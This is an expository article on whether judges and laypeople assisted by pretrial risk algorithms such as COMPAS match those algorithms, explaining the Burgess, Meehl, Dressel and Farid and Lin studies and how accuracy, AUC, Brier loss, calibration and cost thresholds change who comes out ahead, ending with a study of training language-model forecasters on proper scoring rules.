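# Can people assisted by a risk algorithm match the algorithm, and what does the answer mean for human oversight?

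## What is being compared, and the older contest between judgement and formulas

A risk algorithm is a statistical model that estimates the probability of an adverse outcome for one person, such as a missed court date, a new arrest or a loan default. Courts, lenders and welfare agencies use these models but often leave the final decision to an official. Researchers have compared the forecasts of people and formulas since the 1920s. More recently, they have also asked what happens when a person sees the formula's forecast before deciding. Much of the evidence comes from American criminal justice, where forecasts can be checked against fairly clear outcomes such as missed court dates and new arrests.

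### One pretrial case

Suppose police in Broward County, Florida, arrest a 24-year-old man on a felony theft charge, and he has two earlier convictions. A judge must decide whether to release him before trial, and on what terms. The judge knows the charge and his criminal record, hears the lawyers' arguments, sees him for a few minutes, and may have a police report.

The judge may also have a score. COMPAS, a commercial tool and one of the most widely used in the United States, starts from 137 questions that the defendant answers after arrest. According to the description in *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, some of them concern his parents' time in jail and his friends' drug use. It produces a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), another pretrial tool, uses only nine factors. With either tool, the judge decides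 whether to release or detain the defendant and is free to disregard the score.

The judge and the tool work from different information. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write the tool's forecast as f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age and past offences. The judge's forecast is g(X, U, ε). U is the judge's private information, meaning facts about the case that the algorithm lacks, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo. ε is noise, such as the effect of fatigue or an irrelevant detail. Private information is the main reason to expect that a judge could improve on the score, while noise is a reason to expect the judge to do worse.

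### Three questions

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that debates about these tools tend to run together:

- How well does the algorithm predict?
- Does it predict better than people who have no algorithm to help them?
- Do people who see its forecast do better than they would without it?

An algorithm can predict well and still make more errors than people. One review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. AUC is the chance that a tool ranks a random person who reoffends above a random person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The scores are therefore informative, but when Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the PSA's recommendations with the decisions of judges working without it, the recommendations had the higher error rate.

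An algorithm that outperforms people may not help them decide better. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on bail cases and estimated that its release decisions could cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7%. That estimate comes from a simulation in which the model's rule replaces the judges. The simulation does not show how judges would use the model's forecasts, and there would be no gain if they ignored them.

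An algorithm that is less accurate than experts can still make them more accurate. Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, cite medical research in which such models cut the experts' error rate by 85%. This is possible when the models and the experts make mistakes on different cases.

An assisted forecaster is a person who sees the algorithm's forecast before giving a final forecast or decision. For any measure on which a higher score is better, A is the algorithm's average score on a set of cases, H is the average score of unaided people, and C is the average score of assisted forecasters.

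- The gap is A − C, with both scores taken on the same cases.
- Parity is a gap of zero, or one too small to distinguish from zero.
- Augmentation means that C is higher than H: the assisted person beats the unaided person.
- Synergy means that C is higher than both H and A: the assisted person beats the unaided person and the algorithm.

Suppose the algorithm is right about 70 defendants in 100, unaided people about 62 and assisted people about 66. Assisted people do better than unaided people, which is augmentation, but they trail the algorithm by 4 points, so there is no synergy. Green and Chen's experiments produced this pattern. If assisted people were right about 72, there would be synergy and a gap of minus 2. At 70 there would be parity, which anyone can reach by copying every forecast. With only 100 defendants, a gap of 4 points could easily be chance, so parity in a small study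 is weak evidence that assisted people match the algorithm.

### From Burgess to Grove

The contest between unaided people and formulas is much older than experiments with assisted forecasters. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board to predict which men would reoffend after release. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes his method. Burgess chose 21 factors, including age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job. He gave each man a 1 or a 0 on every factor and added up the points. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one reoffended. Of the 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did.

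In his 1928 report, Burgess compared this table with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. When the psychiatrists thought a man unlikely to violate parole, the first was right 85% of the time and the second 80%. When they thought a violation likely, they were right 30% and 51% of the time. Burgess's rule, which looked for at least ten favourable factors, was right 86% and 51% of the time, about the same as the better psychiatrist on each type of prediction. But the psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the table gave a forecast for every man. Their percentages cover only the cases in which they made a prediction, which were presumably the easier ones.

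The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed this study alongside a dozen others in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He used "clinical prediction" to mean a specialist's informal judgement and "statistical prediction" to mean a fixed formula based on past rates. He compared them on questions with a short list of possible answers, gave both the same information, and judged them by their average performance over many cases. On those terms, the formula was seldom worse and often much better.

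Recht argues that the terms of the comparison almost guarantee this result. For people whose recorded facts are identical, the best forecast depends only on how often the outcome occurs among them. If a rule has good estimates of those rates from past cases, a person with the same information cannot expect to beat it, provided the future resembles the past. Recht adds that it often does not, and that rules lose accuracy as populations change. In a courtroom the information is also unequal, because the judge has facts that the record lacks. Meehl accepted that a clinician might notice something the table leaves out, but he answered that someone must then count how often such hunches turn out right.

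Later reviews support Meehl, though summaries often omit that clinicians and rules frequently performed about equally well. Grove and colleagues (2000) collected 136 comparisons between clinicians and mechanical rules. The rule was ahead by roughly five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were within about five points of each other in 48%, and clinicians were clearly ahead in under 6%. Near-ties were therefore the most common result, but the rule won clearly about eight times as often as clinicians did, and some of the rule's wins were large. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 48 comparisons, of which 52% favoured statistical methods, 38% were about level and 10% favoured clinicians.

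The evidence was less consistent for crime. Tan and colleagues point out that people and formulas were similarly accurate in all three recidivism studies in Grove's collection that tracked accuracy. But Ægisdóttir and colleagues judged formulas clearly better at predicting violence and other criminal behaviour.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, reopened the question with a direct test. They drew 1,000 defendants from the Broward County records and paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small tasks, to predict whether defendants would commit another crime within two years. The workers read a short description of each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record, and after every answer they learned whether they had been right. Twenty workers judged each defendant. Their majority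 verdict was correct for 67% of defendants and COMPAS was correct for 65.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Dartmouth College's announcement of Dressel and Farid's study, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), reports Dressel's argument that the findings call into question the entire use of such instruments in courtrooms. It also reports that two variables, age and number of prior convictions, are enough to match the accuracy of COMPAS. That second finding counts against an elaborate commercial product, but hardly against formulas in general, since a rule with two inputs is also a formula.

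The 67% is the accuracy of a crowd of twenty voting together. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalysed the same data and found that individual workers ranged from 38% to 80% correct, with a mean of 62%. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, stress that the lead of COMPAS over individual laypeople was small but statistically significant. COMPAS was thus more accurate than the average layperson but less accurate than the crowd. A bail hearing normally has one judge, so the figure for individuals is more relevant. The crowd's advantage also depends on scoring each answer as simply right or wrong. When Bansak scored the crowd's vote shares as probabilities, they did worse than two statistical models.

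Holsinger and colleagues also objected to the help that the workers received. The workers were given a handful of preselected strong predictors, whereas a real case file is full of material unrelated to risk. They also received running feedback, which amounted to training that judges rarely get. Several of these critics have spent their careers developing and studying risk tools, though they report no ties to COMPAS, and their objections could be tested regardless.

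Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested them with 645 participants and four datasets. Participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no, and were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. Two of the datasets came from Broward County, one covering any new arrest and the other covering arrest for a violent crime. Counting any probability above 50% as a "yes", the shares of correct forecasts on these two datasets were as follows:

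| Outcome (how common it was) | People, no feedback | People, with feedback | COMPAS | Lin and colleagues' own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest (48%) | 62% | 64% | 65% | 68% |
| Violent arrest (11%) | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

These are averages over individual participants, with no pooling. For participants who received feedback, the averages cover only the last ten of 50 answers, when they had had time to learn.

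The first row reproduces Dressel and Farid's result. It also shows that feedback made little difference there, since people without it did only two points worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that Dressel and Farid's laypeople probably did well because of the feedback, which seems too strong a claim for this dataset.

Feedback matters in the second row. Only 11% of these defendants had a violent arrest, so answering "no" every time would be right for about 89% of them. COMPAS did no better than that. People without feedback were right only 60% of the time because they overestimated the risk, even though the instructions repeatedly stated the true rate. In the original experiment, where close to half of the defendants reoffended, the same tendency would have reduced their accuracy only slightly.

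The other two datasets used the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a tool that covers things like work and substance use as well as criminal history. In one, 29% of people were rearrested, and in the other, 9% went back to prison. Participants did worse than the tool in both. Lin and colleagues gave some participants the short description and others one with ten risk factors. The longer version barely changed how well people ranked defendants by risk, but it improved the statistical model. In the 9% dataset, the half of the cases that participants rated riskiest after reading the longer description contained 58% of those who were reincarcerated. Random sorting would give 50%. The riskiest half by LSI-R score contained 74%, and the riskiest half by Lin and colleagues' own model contained 80%.

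So the laypeople did about as well as the algorithm when a few simple facts carried most of the information and the outcome was about as likely as not. Feedback could largely correct their estimates of how common reoffending was, but Lin and colleagues expected it to help less with telling one defendant from another. All the added facts were relevant to risk, so the experiment did not test the effect of irrelevant details in a real file, which might make people's predictions worse. The participants also were not judges and had no private information, so judges who have such information might do better.

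Pooling also accounts for some of the difference between the two studies. Lin and colleagues calculated an AUC for each participant and then averaged the results. Dressel and Farid calculated theirs from the share of workers who answered "yes" about each defendant, and a crowd often ranks cases better than its average member does.

No participant in either study saw an algorithm's forecast, so neither measures the gap. Tan and colleagues came closer by combining the crowd's answers with the COMPAS scores after the fact. Both were right about 49.0% of the defendants and both wrong about 18.9%. COMPAS alone was right about 16.2%, and the crowd alone about 15.9%. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would be right about 81% of defendants, far more than either. But Tan and colleagues found no way to tell which to trust. The defendants whom only COMPAS judged correctly were similar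 in age and record to those whom only the crowd judged correctly. On the disputed cases, a model with the defendants' features and both scores reached an AUC of 0.60, against 0.59 for a model without COMPAS. On this evidence, a judge would need some fact that is not in the record to know when to overrule the score.

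## How the scoring measure affects who comes out ahead

Even if a judge knows a useful fact that is missing from the record, whether the judge outperforms the algorithm still depends on how researchers score them. The same answers can do well on one measure and badly on another, as a made-up set of 20 cases shows.

### Twenty cases

Of 20 defendants released before trial, six miss their court date and 14 appear. The algorithm gives each defendant a probability of missing court. A person judges the same defendants but answers only 1 (will miss court) or 0 (will appear).

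| Forecaster | Forecast | Cases | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 0.4 | 10 | 4 |
| Algorithm | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Person | 0 | 15 | 3 |

The arithmetic is the same whether or not the person saw the algorithm's forecast first. With so few cases, any difference between the person and the algorithm could be due to chance, so the example shows how the measures work but isn't evidence of how well people forecast.

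### Counting right answers

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a yes-or-no answer matches the outcome. Scoring a probability this way requires a threshold, often 0.5, and every forecast at or above it counts as a "yes". Each case is then a true positive (TP, flagged and ended badly), a false positive (FP, flagged but ended well), a true negative (TN, not flagged and ended well) or a false negative (FN, not flagged but ended badly).

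- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all cases.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless cases that the forecaster flags.
- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of bad outcomes that the forecaster flags.

The person is right about three of the flagged defendants and 12 of the others, or 15 out of 20 (75%). The algorithm's forecasts never reach 0.5, so it flags nobody and is right only about the 14 who appear (70%). Its false positive rate is zero, compared with 2 in 14 for the person, but it flags none of the six who miss court, while the person flags three.

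Answering "no" for everyone would also score 70%, so the algorithm's forecasts contribute nothing to that figure. The same answer would have matched COMPAS on violent arrests in Lin and colleagues' data. With a threshold of 0.3, the algorithm flags the ten defendants at 0.4. It correctly flags four of the six who miss court, but it also raises six false alarms, and its accuracy drops to 60%. Whether that is worse depends on how bad a missed court date is compared with a needless detention, and accuracy counts the two as equal. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore describe the choice of threshold as a normative matter that data alone cannot settle.

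### Ranking the cases

AUC does not use a threshold. It measures discrimination, the ability to give higher forecasts to cases that turn out badly than to cases that do not. AUC is the average score across every possible pair of one case that turned out badly and one that did not. A pair scores 1 if the bad case has the higher forecast, 0 if it has the lower one, and one half if the forecasts are equal. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) also follows this usual convention for ties.

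Six bad outcomes and 14 good ones make 84 pairs. The algorithm orders 32 correctly, ties 40 and gets 12 wrong. With each tie counted as half, its AUC is 52/84, or 0.62. The person orders 36 correctly, ties 42 and gets six wrong, for an AUC of 57/84, or 0.68. The person again scores higher, despite using only two answers and leaving half the pairs tied.

AUC is the usual measure in studies of criminal justice tools because it needs no threshold. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of nine sentencing tools in which AUC ranged from 0.42, which is worse than chance, to 0.82. In studies with more than 500 people, the range narrowed to 0.57 to 0.75.

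However, AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it can be high even when the numbers themselves are badly wrong. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold that specialists often recommend for more extensive surgery, however likely she was to have cancer.

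### Scoring the probabilities themselves

Brier loss uses the numbers. For N cases, with forecast p and outcome y (1 if the case ends badly, 0 if it does not), it is the average squared error:

Brier loss = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier loss is better, and Brier reward is one minus the loss, so a higher reward is better. Statisticians use both conventions, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes, so readers have to check which one a study reports.

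For the ten defendants at 0.4, the algorithm's loss is 0.36 on each of the four who miss court and 0.16 on each of the six who appear, a total of 2.4. For the ten at 0.2, the total is 1.6. The combined loss of 4.0 across 20 defendants gives an average of 0.20. The person's loss is 1 on each of five wrong answers and 0 on the other 15, an average of 0.25. Brier reward is one minus the average loss, so the algorithm leads by 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05, although the person was ahead on accuracy and AUC. Someone who knew nothing about the defendants and answered 0.5 every time would also have an average loss of 0.25.

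Researchers often prefer Brier loss because it is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. The expected Brier loss is

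q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), which comes from the uncertainty of the outcome. The other term, (p − q)², is zero only when the report equals the belief. Someone who believes the probability is 0.4 can expect a loss of 0.24 by reporting 0.4 and 0.40 by reporting 0.

Accuracy gives forecasters no such reason to be honest. At a threshold of 0.5, a forecaster who believes the risk is 0.4 has a 60% chance of being right whether they report 0.4, 0.1 or 0, because all three count as a "no". At other thresholds, a false report can improve the expected score. If the threshold is 0.2, someone who believes the risk is 0.3 has a 30% chance of being right if they report 0.3, which counts as a "yes", and a 70% chance if they report 0.1, which counts as a "no". Van Calster and colleagues call measures with this defect improper, and find it in all the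 right-or-wrong measures they review, at any clinically relevant threshold other than 0.5 or the base rate (the share of all cases that end badly).

They class AUC as "semi-proper", meaning that many false forecasts can match the average score of the true probabilities but none can beat it. Prati and Johari conclude that AUC need not be proper at all in their more general framework. Either way, a forecaster rewarded according to AUC would have no reason to report 0.4 rather than 0.004 as long as the forecasts stayed in the same order.

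All this bears on how to read a comparison with judges. A participant whose pay depends on Brier loss has a reason to state a careful probability. A judge who detains or releases a defendant states no probability, and a researcher who codes those decisions as 1 and 0 puts the judge in the position of the person in the example. (Developers can also fit a model by minimising a proper score, but that is a separate choice from using one to judge the results.)

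### Bad calibration or too little information?

The person's 0.25 could mean that the person cannot tell risky defendants from safe ones, or that the answers 1 and 0 are too extreme. A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates the two. Write b for the base rate and q(p) for the observed frequency of bad outcomes among cases with forecast p. Then

Brier loss = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution

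- Uncertainty is b(1 − b). It depends on the cases and is the same for every forecaster.
- Miscalibration is the average of (p − q(p))², the squared distance between each forecast and the frequency that goes with it.
- Resolution is the average of (q(p) − b)². It is large when a forecaster sorts cases into groups whose outcomes really differ.

A skill score compares a forecaster with someone who forecasts the base rate for every case: skill = 1 − (forecaster's loss / loss of the base-rate forecast). A score of 0 means the forecaster does no better than the base rate, and 1 means the forecasts are perfect. In the example, the base rate is 0.3, and forecasting 0.3 for everyone gives a loss of 0.21.

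| Forecast | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier loss | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for everyone | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Algorithm | 0.21 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Person, answering 1 or 0 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| Person, recoded as 0.6 or 0.2 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The person has a higher loss than the algorithm because their scores are poorly calibrated, even though their resolution is three times the algorithm's. Only 60% of the defendants they scored 1 missed court, and 20% of those they scored 0 did. If a researcher replaces each 1 with 0.6 and each 0 with 0.2, the same five defendants remain at the top and the AUC does not change, but the person's loss falls to 0.18, which is lower than the algorithm's.

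The recoding slightly overstates the person's performance, because 0.6 and 0.2 were calculated from the same 20 outcomes used to score them. A fair test would calculate both numbers from the person's earlier cases. Five flagged defendants are also far too few to establish that the right number is 0.6 rather than, say, 0.4.

A check on averages alone would have missed the problem. Van Calster and colleagues describe four levels of calibration, the weakest of which requires only that the average forecast match the overall rate. The person came close to meeting it, implicitly predicting five missed court dates when there were six. The errors appear only when flagged and unflagged defendants are checked separately.

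The skill score also helps with comparisons across studies, since raw Brier losses depend on how common the outcome is. In Lin and colleagues' two Broward County datasets, forecasting the base rate for every defendant would give a loss of about 0.25 for any new arrest (48% of defendants) and 0.10 for violent arrest (11%). A loss of 0.15 would therefore be much better than the base-rate forecast for any arrest but much worse than it for violent arrest.

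Readers can seldom make this kind of diagnosis for the tools that courts use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few validation studies give calibration figures. A judge cannot tell from a published AUC whether four in ten of the defendants given a 40% forecast go on to reoffend.

### Nearly equal losses, different forecasts

Two sets of forecasts can have the same Brier loss without being equally well calibrated. In *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons*, Nakatani and Hashimoto (2026) compared three models that predict whether a hospital patient with diabetes will be readmitted within 30 days. The data covered 69,973 patients from 130 American hospitals, 9.0% of whom were readmitted. They fitted the models on two thirds of the patients and tested them on the other 23,325.

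All three models used the same facts about each patient. They were an ordinary logistic regression, LASSO (a logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks its weights towards zero), and a random forest (which averages the results of many decision trees).

| Model | Brier loss | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.07991 | 0.620 | 0.80 |
| LASSO | 0.07984 | 0.621 | 0.88 |
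| Random forest | 0.08009 | 0.618 | 0.71 |

A calibration slope of 1 means the forecasts have about the right spread. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low. All three models had this fault, the random forest most of all. Its 95% confidence interval for the slope was 0.636 to 0.791, just below LASSO's interval of 0.792 to 0.975. The random forest's forecasts were also somewhat too high on average. None of this is visible in the Brier losses, which differ by at most 0.00025.

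Nakatani and Hashimoto break that difference into parts. The random forest's forecasts were more spread out than LASSO's, which added 0.00073 to its loss. But part of the extra spread came from higher forecasts for patients who did return, which reduced the loss by 0.00051. An average forecast that was too high accounts for the remaining 0.00002 or so. The two large parts largely cancel, and the confidence interval for the total difference includes zero.

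The low base rate also makes the models' losses similar. Forecasting 9% for every patient would give a loss of about 0.08. None of the models improves on that by much, and their losses differ only in the fourth decimal place. Court outcomes such as violent rearrest are about as rare. A study of such an outcome that finds similar Brier losses for people and an algorithm should also report calibration and AUC, because one may rank the cases better while the other gives better probabilities.

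### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

None of these measures includes the cost of a mistake. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the cost-weighted loss is

Cost = k × misses + false alarms

Suppose a case has probability p of being positive, and missing a positive case does k times as much harm as a false alarm. A forecaster who wants to keep expected harm low should flag the case when the expected harm of ignoring it, k × p, exceeds the expected harm of flagging it, 1 − p. That happens when p is above 1/(1 + k), the cost-matched threshold. The 10% threshold for ovarian surgery corresponds to k = 9, which implies that operating on a malignant tumour does nine times as much good as an unnecessary operation does harm. The ADNEX researchers consulted clinicians from several countries, who gave thresholds between 5% and 40%.

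Suppose failing to flag someone who misses court counts as much as five false alarms (k = 5). The person's three misses and two false alarms then total 17. At the default threshold of 0.5, the algorithm does worse than the person, because it misses all six defendants who fail to appear, for a total of 30. But the proper threshold for k = 5 is one sixth. Both of the algorithm's forecasts are above that, so it flags all 20 defendants and does better than the person, with 14 false alarms and a total of 14.

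It is a hollow victory for the algorithm, since flagging everyone requires no forecast at all. The person's recoded answers, 0.6 and 0.2, are also all above one sixth and would lead to the same decision. At this ratio of costs neither forecaster has information that is worth anything to the court. At other ratios the information does matter:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Matching threshold | Algorithm flags | Algorithm's cost | Person's cost |
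|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | nobody | 3 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | nobody | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.33 | the ten at 0.4 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.17 | everyone | 14 | 17 |
| 9 | 0.10 | everyone | 14 | 29 |

The person's original yes-or-no answers have a lower total weighted error than the algorithm's flags when a miss counts between two thirds as much and four times as much as a false alarm, which corresponds to thresholds from 0.6 down to 0.2. Outside that range the algorithm has the lower error, because only the algorithm's flags change with the threshold.

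This also explains the person's poor Brier loss. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) explains, drawing on the forecasting literature, that Brier loss is an equally weighted average of decision losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1. At threshold c, a miss counts as a loss of 1 − c and a false alarm as a loss of c. A case that ends badly is a miss at every threshold above its forecast p, so its losses over those thresholds add up to (1 − p)²/2. A case that ends well is a false alarm at every threshold below p, so its losses add up to p²/2. Doubling these totals gives the Brier loss.

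The person has an advantage at thresholds between 0.2 and 0.6, but larger losses at the extremes outweigh it. The extremes may not matter to a court. If nobody there thinks a missed hearing is as bad as nine needless detentions, performance at a threshold of 0.1 is irrelevant. *A Consequentialist Critique* proposes averaging only over a plausible range of thresholds, and the person would win on the range from 0.2 to 0.6. But the result is meaningful only if someone chooses the range before seeing who it favours.

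By contrast, log loss, another strictly proper rule, puts most weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The person gave a probability of zero to five outcomes that happened (three missed court dates and two appearances), so the person's log loss is infinite. Strictly proper rules all reward honest forecasts, but they can differ greatly in how heavily they penalize this kind of error.

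### Recht's argument about averages

The best answer for the algorithm's two groups of defendants depends on the measure. Accuracy is highest when the answer is "no" for everyone. Brier loss is lowest with predictions of 0.4 for one group and 0.2 for the other. If a miss counts as much as five false alarms, the best choice is to flag all 20. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that once people agree on the metric, the best procedure follows from it. He bases his argument that statistical rules beat clinical judgement almost by definition on this idea.

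1. Each case has recorded data x and an outcome y of 0 or 1. The forecaster gives a forecast p, and a scoring function S(p, y), chosen in advance, grades it.
2. The forecaster's result is the average score over all N cases.
3. Cases with the same recorded data must receive the same forecast, p(x).
4. The average can therefore be rearranged by group. If n is the number of cases with data x, and q the share of them that end badly, the group contributes (n/N) × [q × S(p(x), 1) + (1 − q) × S(p(x), 0)].
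5. Nothing in the bracket depends on the individual, only on q and the forecast. So the best forecast for each group depends only on q, and for Brier loss or any other proper rule it is q itself.

The forecaster with the most accurate estimates of those group rates therefore gets the best score, which favours a rule built from past cases. Any difference between a person's forecast and the group's rate adds to the expected loss, and so does giving two identical records different forecasts because of when they were reviewed.

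Recht's derivation describes the best possible rule for a given record, but it does not show that COMPAS or the PSA comes close to that rule. The rates in step 5 are those of the cases being scored, and they are known only afterwards. A real tool has to rely on estimates from older cases, and Recht lists several ways these can go wrong: the tool may use too few facts, it may use so many that no consistent pattern emerges, or the records may have gaps. A person can beat a poor tool using only the same data.

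An older objection concerns step 2. The psychologist Gordon Allport wrote in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80% chance of doing so, because his prospects depend on his own life and not on population frequencies. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered doctors who argued this way that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients is no guide either. Recht places Meehl between the two, though closer to Hill. Average scores cannot settle the dispute, because whether one person turns up cannot show that a forecast of 0.4 for that person was right or wrong. Recht concludes in favor of discretion, partly because a trial judge may consider benefits that no such score includes.

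### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known test of the argument. In his example, a table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg, which is not in the table. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the probability that he goes near zero and will almost certainly be right.

Step 3 fails. This Friday is identical to the others in the table, so the rule has to give it the same 0.9, but the person who has seen the leg gives it a different forecast. The rest of the derivation still holds, because if the leg is added to the recorded data, the best forecast is again a rate, this time the rate for Fridays with a broken leg. The algorithm does not have that rate, but the person has a good idea of it. Recht mainly emphasizes scoring by averages. The broken leg suggests that the assumption of equal data matters more, since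 a person who spots real broken legs and otherwise copies the table also wins when scored by averages.

Suppose the record sorts the 20 defendants into only the algorithm's two groups. By Recht's argument, no forecast based on that record alone can have a Brier loss below 0.20. The person's recoded answers have a loss of 0.18, so the person must be telling apart defendants with the same record, either by luck or by using private information.

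Suppose all five flagged defendants come from the group the algorithm scored at 0.4. Three of those five missed court, as did one of the other five in the group, so the algorithm's 0.4 is the average of two different rates, 0.6 and 0.2. Forecasting those two rates separately reduces the Brier loss by an average of 0.2², or 0.04, over the group's ten cases, and so by 0.02 over all 20. Nakatani and Hashimoto give the general rule that when forecasts make ideal use of the information behind them, added information reduces Brier loss by exactly as much as it increases the variance of the forecasts. Here the variance rises by the same 0.02, from 0.01 to 0.03.

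Meehl demanded that someone count how often such hunches are right, and Brier loss determines how often they must be right to improve the forecasts. If Glotz's leg really is broken and he stays at home, cutting the forecast that he will go out from 0.9 to zero lowers the loss by 0.81. If the person only imagines a reason for him to stay in, and the chance that he goes out is still 0.9, the same change raises the loss by 0.81 on average. Dropping to zero therefore reduces the average loss only if more than half of the supposed broken legs are real.

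A smaller adjustment can improve the score even when the person is right less often. If one in five suspected broken legs is real, Glotz goes out on 72% of the Fridays when someone suspects one. Lowering the forecast from 0.9 to 0.72 on those Fridays improves the average score slightly, while lowering it to zero makes the score much worse. A person with real private information can therefore score worse than the table by reacting too strongly to that information.

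The benefit of knowing a rare fact is also hard to detect in an average score. If Glotz has a broken leg on one Friday in 100 and the person copies the table on the other 99, the person's average Brier loss is about 0.089 and the table's is 0.097. A study of a few dozen Fridays would probably include no broken leg, so the person and the table would tie.

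## What the algorithm was trained to do

Developers choose a training objective before researchers choose a scoring measure. The objective specifies a quantity for the model to minimise, such as Brier loss, and an outcome for it to predict, such as a new arrest within two years. Officials have no such written objective. If a test rewards what the developers were aiming for and the official was aiming for something else, part of the gap between the official's and the algorithm's scores comes from this difference in aims and has little to do with skill.

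### Training on the measure used in the test

Recht's argument about averages applies when developers fit a model by minimising Brier loss on past cases and researchers then use Brier loss to compare it with people on new cases. The developers have thousands of past cases from which to estimate each group's rate.

Whether people have the same goal depends on what the researchers tell them and pay them for. Without such guidance, a judge who rates a defendant's risk from 0 to 100 might answer 60 to mean "riskier than most", while believing that 30% of such defendants miss court. If a researcher reads the 60 as a probability, the judge's expected loss rises by (0.6 − 0.3)², or 0.09, even if the judge's belief is correct.

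In a fair test, researchers explain the score, let people practise, and test them on cases that the developers did not use to fit the algorithm. Practice can make a large difference, as it did for violent arrests in Lin and colleagues' study. When a test meets these conditions, the algorithm's training is not an unfair advantage, because people also know which outcome to predict, but the result applies only to that outcome.

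### Training on a related measure

Logistic regression, a common method for building risk algorithms, normally minimises log loss, but researchers may then judge the model by Brier loss. Both are proper scoring rules, and the same forecast is best for each group under both. The choice between them should therefore hardly matter if there is plenty of data and the model is flexible enough.

The choice between Brier loss and log loss can matter when the model is too simple to give each group its own rate. Suppose 5% of defendants without a record and 40% of those with one miss court, and the two groups are equally large, but the model must give people with a record exactly twice the forecast of those without. Minimising Brier loss gives forecasts of 0.17 and 0.34, while minimising log loss gives about 0.16 and 0.31. The forecasts differ slightly, but the Brier loss is about 0.153 either way.

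A person who tries to state an honest probability has much the same goal as developers who train a model on log loss or Brier loss. Training the algorithm on log loss and testing it on Brier loss should, if it has any effect, put the algorithm at a small disadvantage. So if the algorithm still wins, the choice of log loss is a poor explanation. Researchers can check by refitting the model on Brier loss and seeing whether the gap changes.

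Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) ran a check of this kind on language models in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, such as whether a candidate would win an election. Each version saw only news from before a cutoff date and wrote eight answers to each question. Training made the answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely. The versions differed only in the scoring rule that supplied the reward. The five rules, all strictly proper, were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two "beta" scores. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts most weight on probabilities near 0.5.

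The test used 965 other questions, and each model made five forecasts per question. Calibration error here is the average distance between forecasts and observed frequencies, after sorting the forecasts into ten bands.

| Training rule | Brier loss | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
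| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Four of the five trained models had nearly the same Brier loss, and AUC varied little. Calibration varied more, and the Beta(8,8) model's calibration error was more than twice the log-trained model's. Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide each trained model's improvement over the original model into less bias (forecasts too high or too low on average), more information (forecasts that track outcomes better) and less noise (random variation). The Brier-trained model gained more from information, and the log-trained model gained more from reduced noise.

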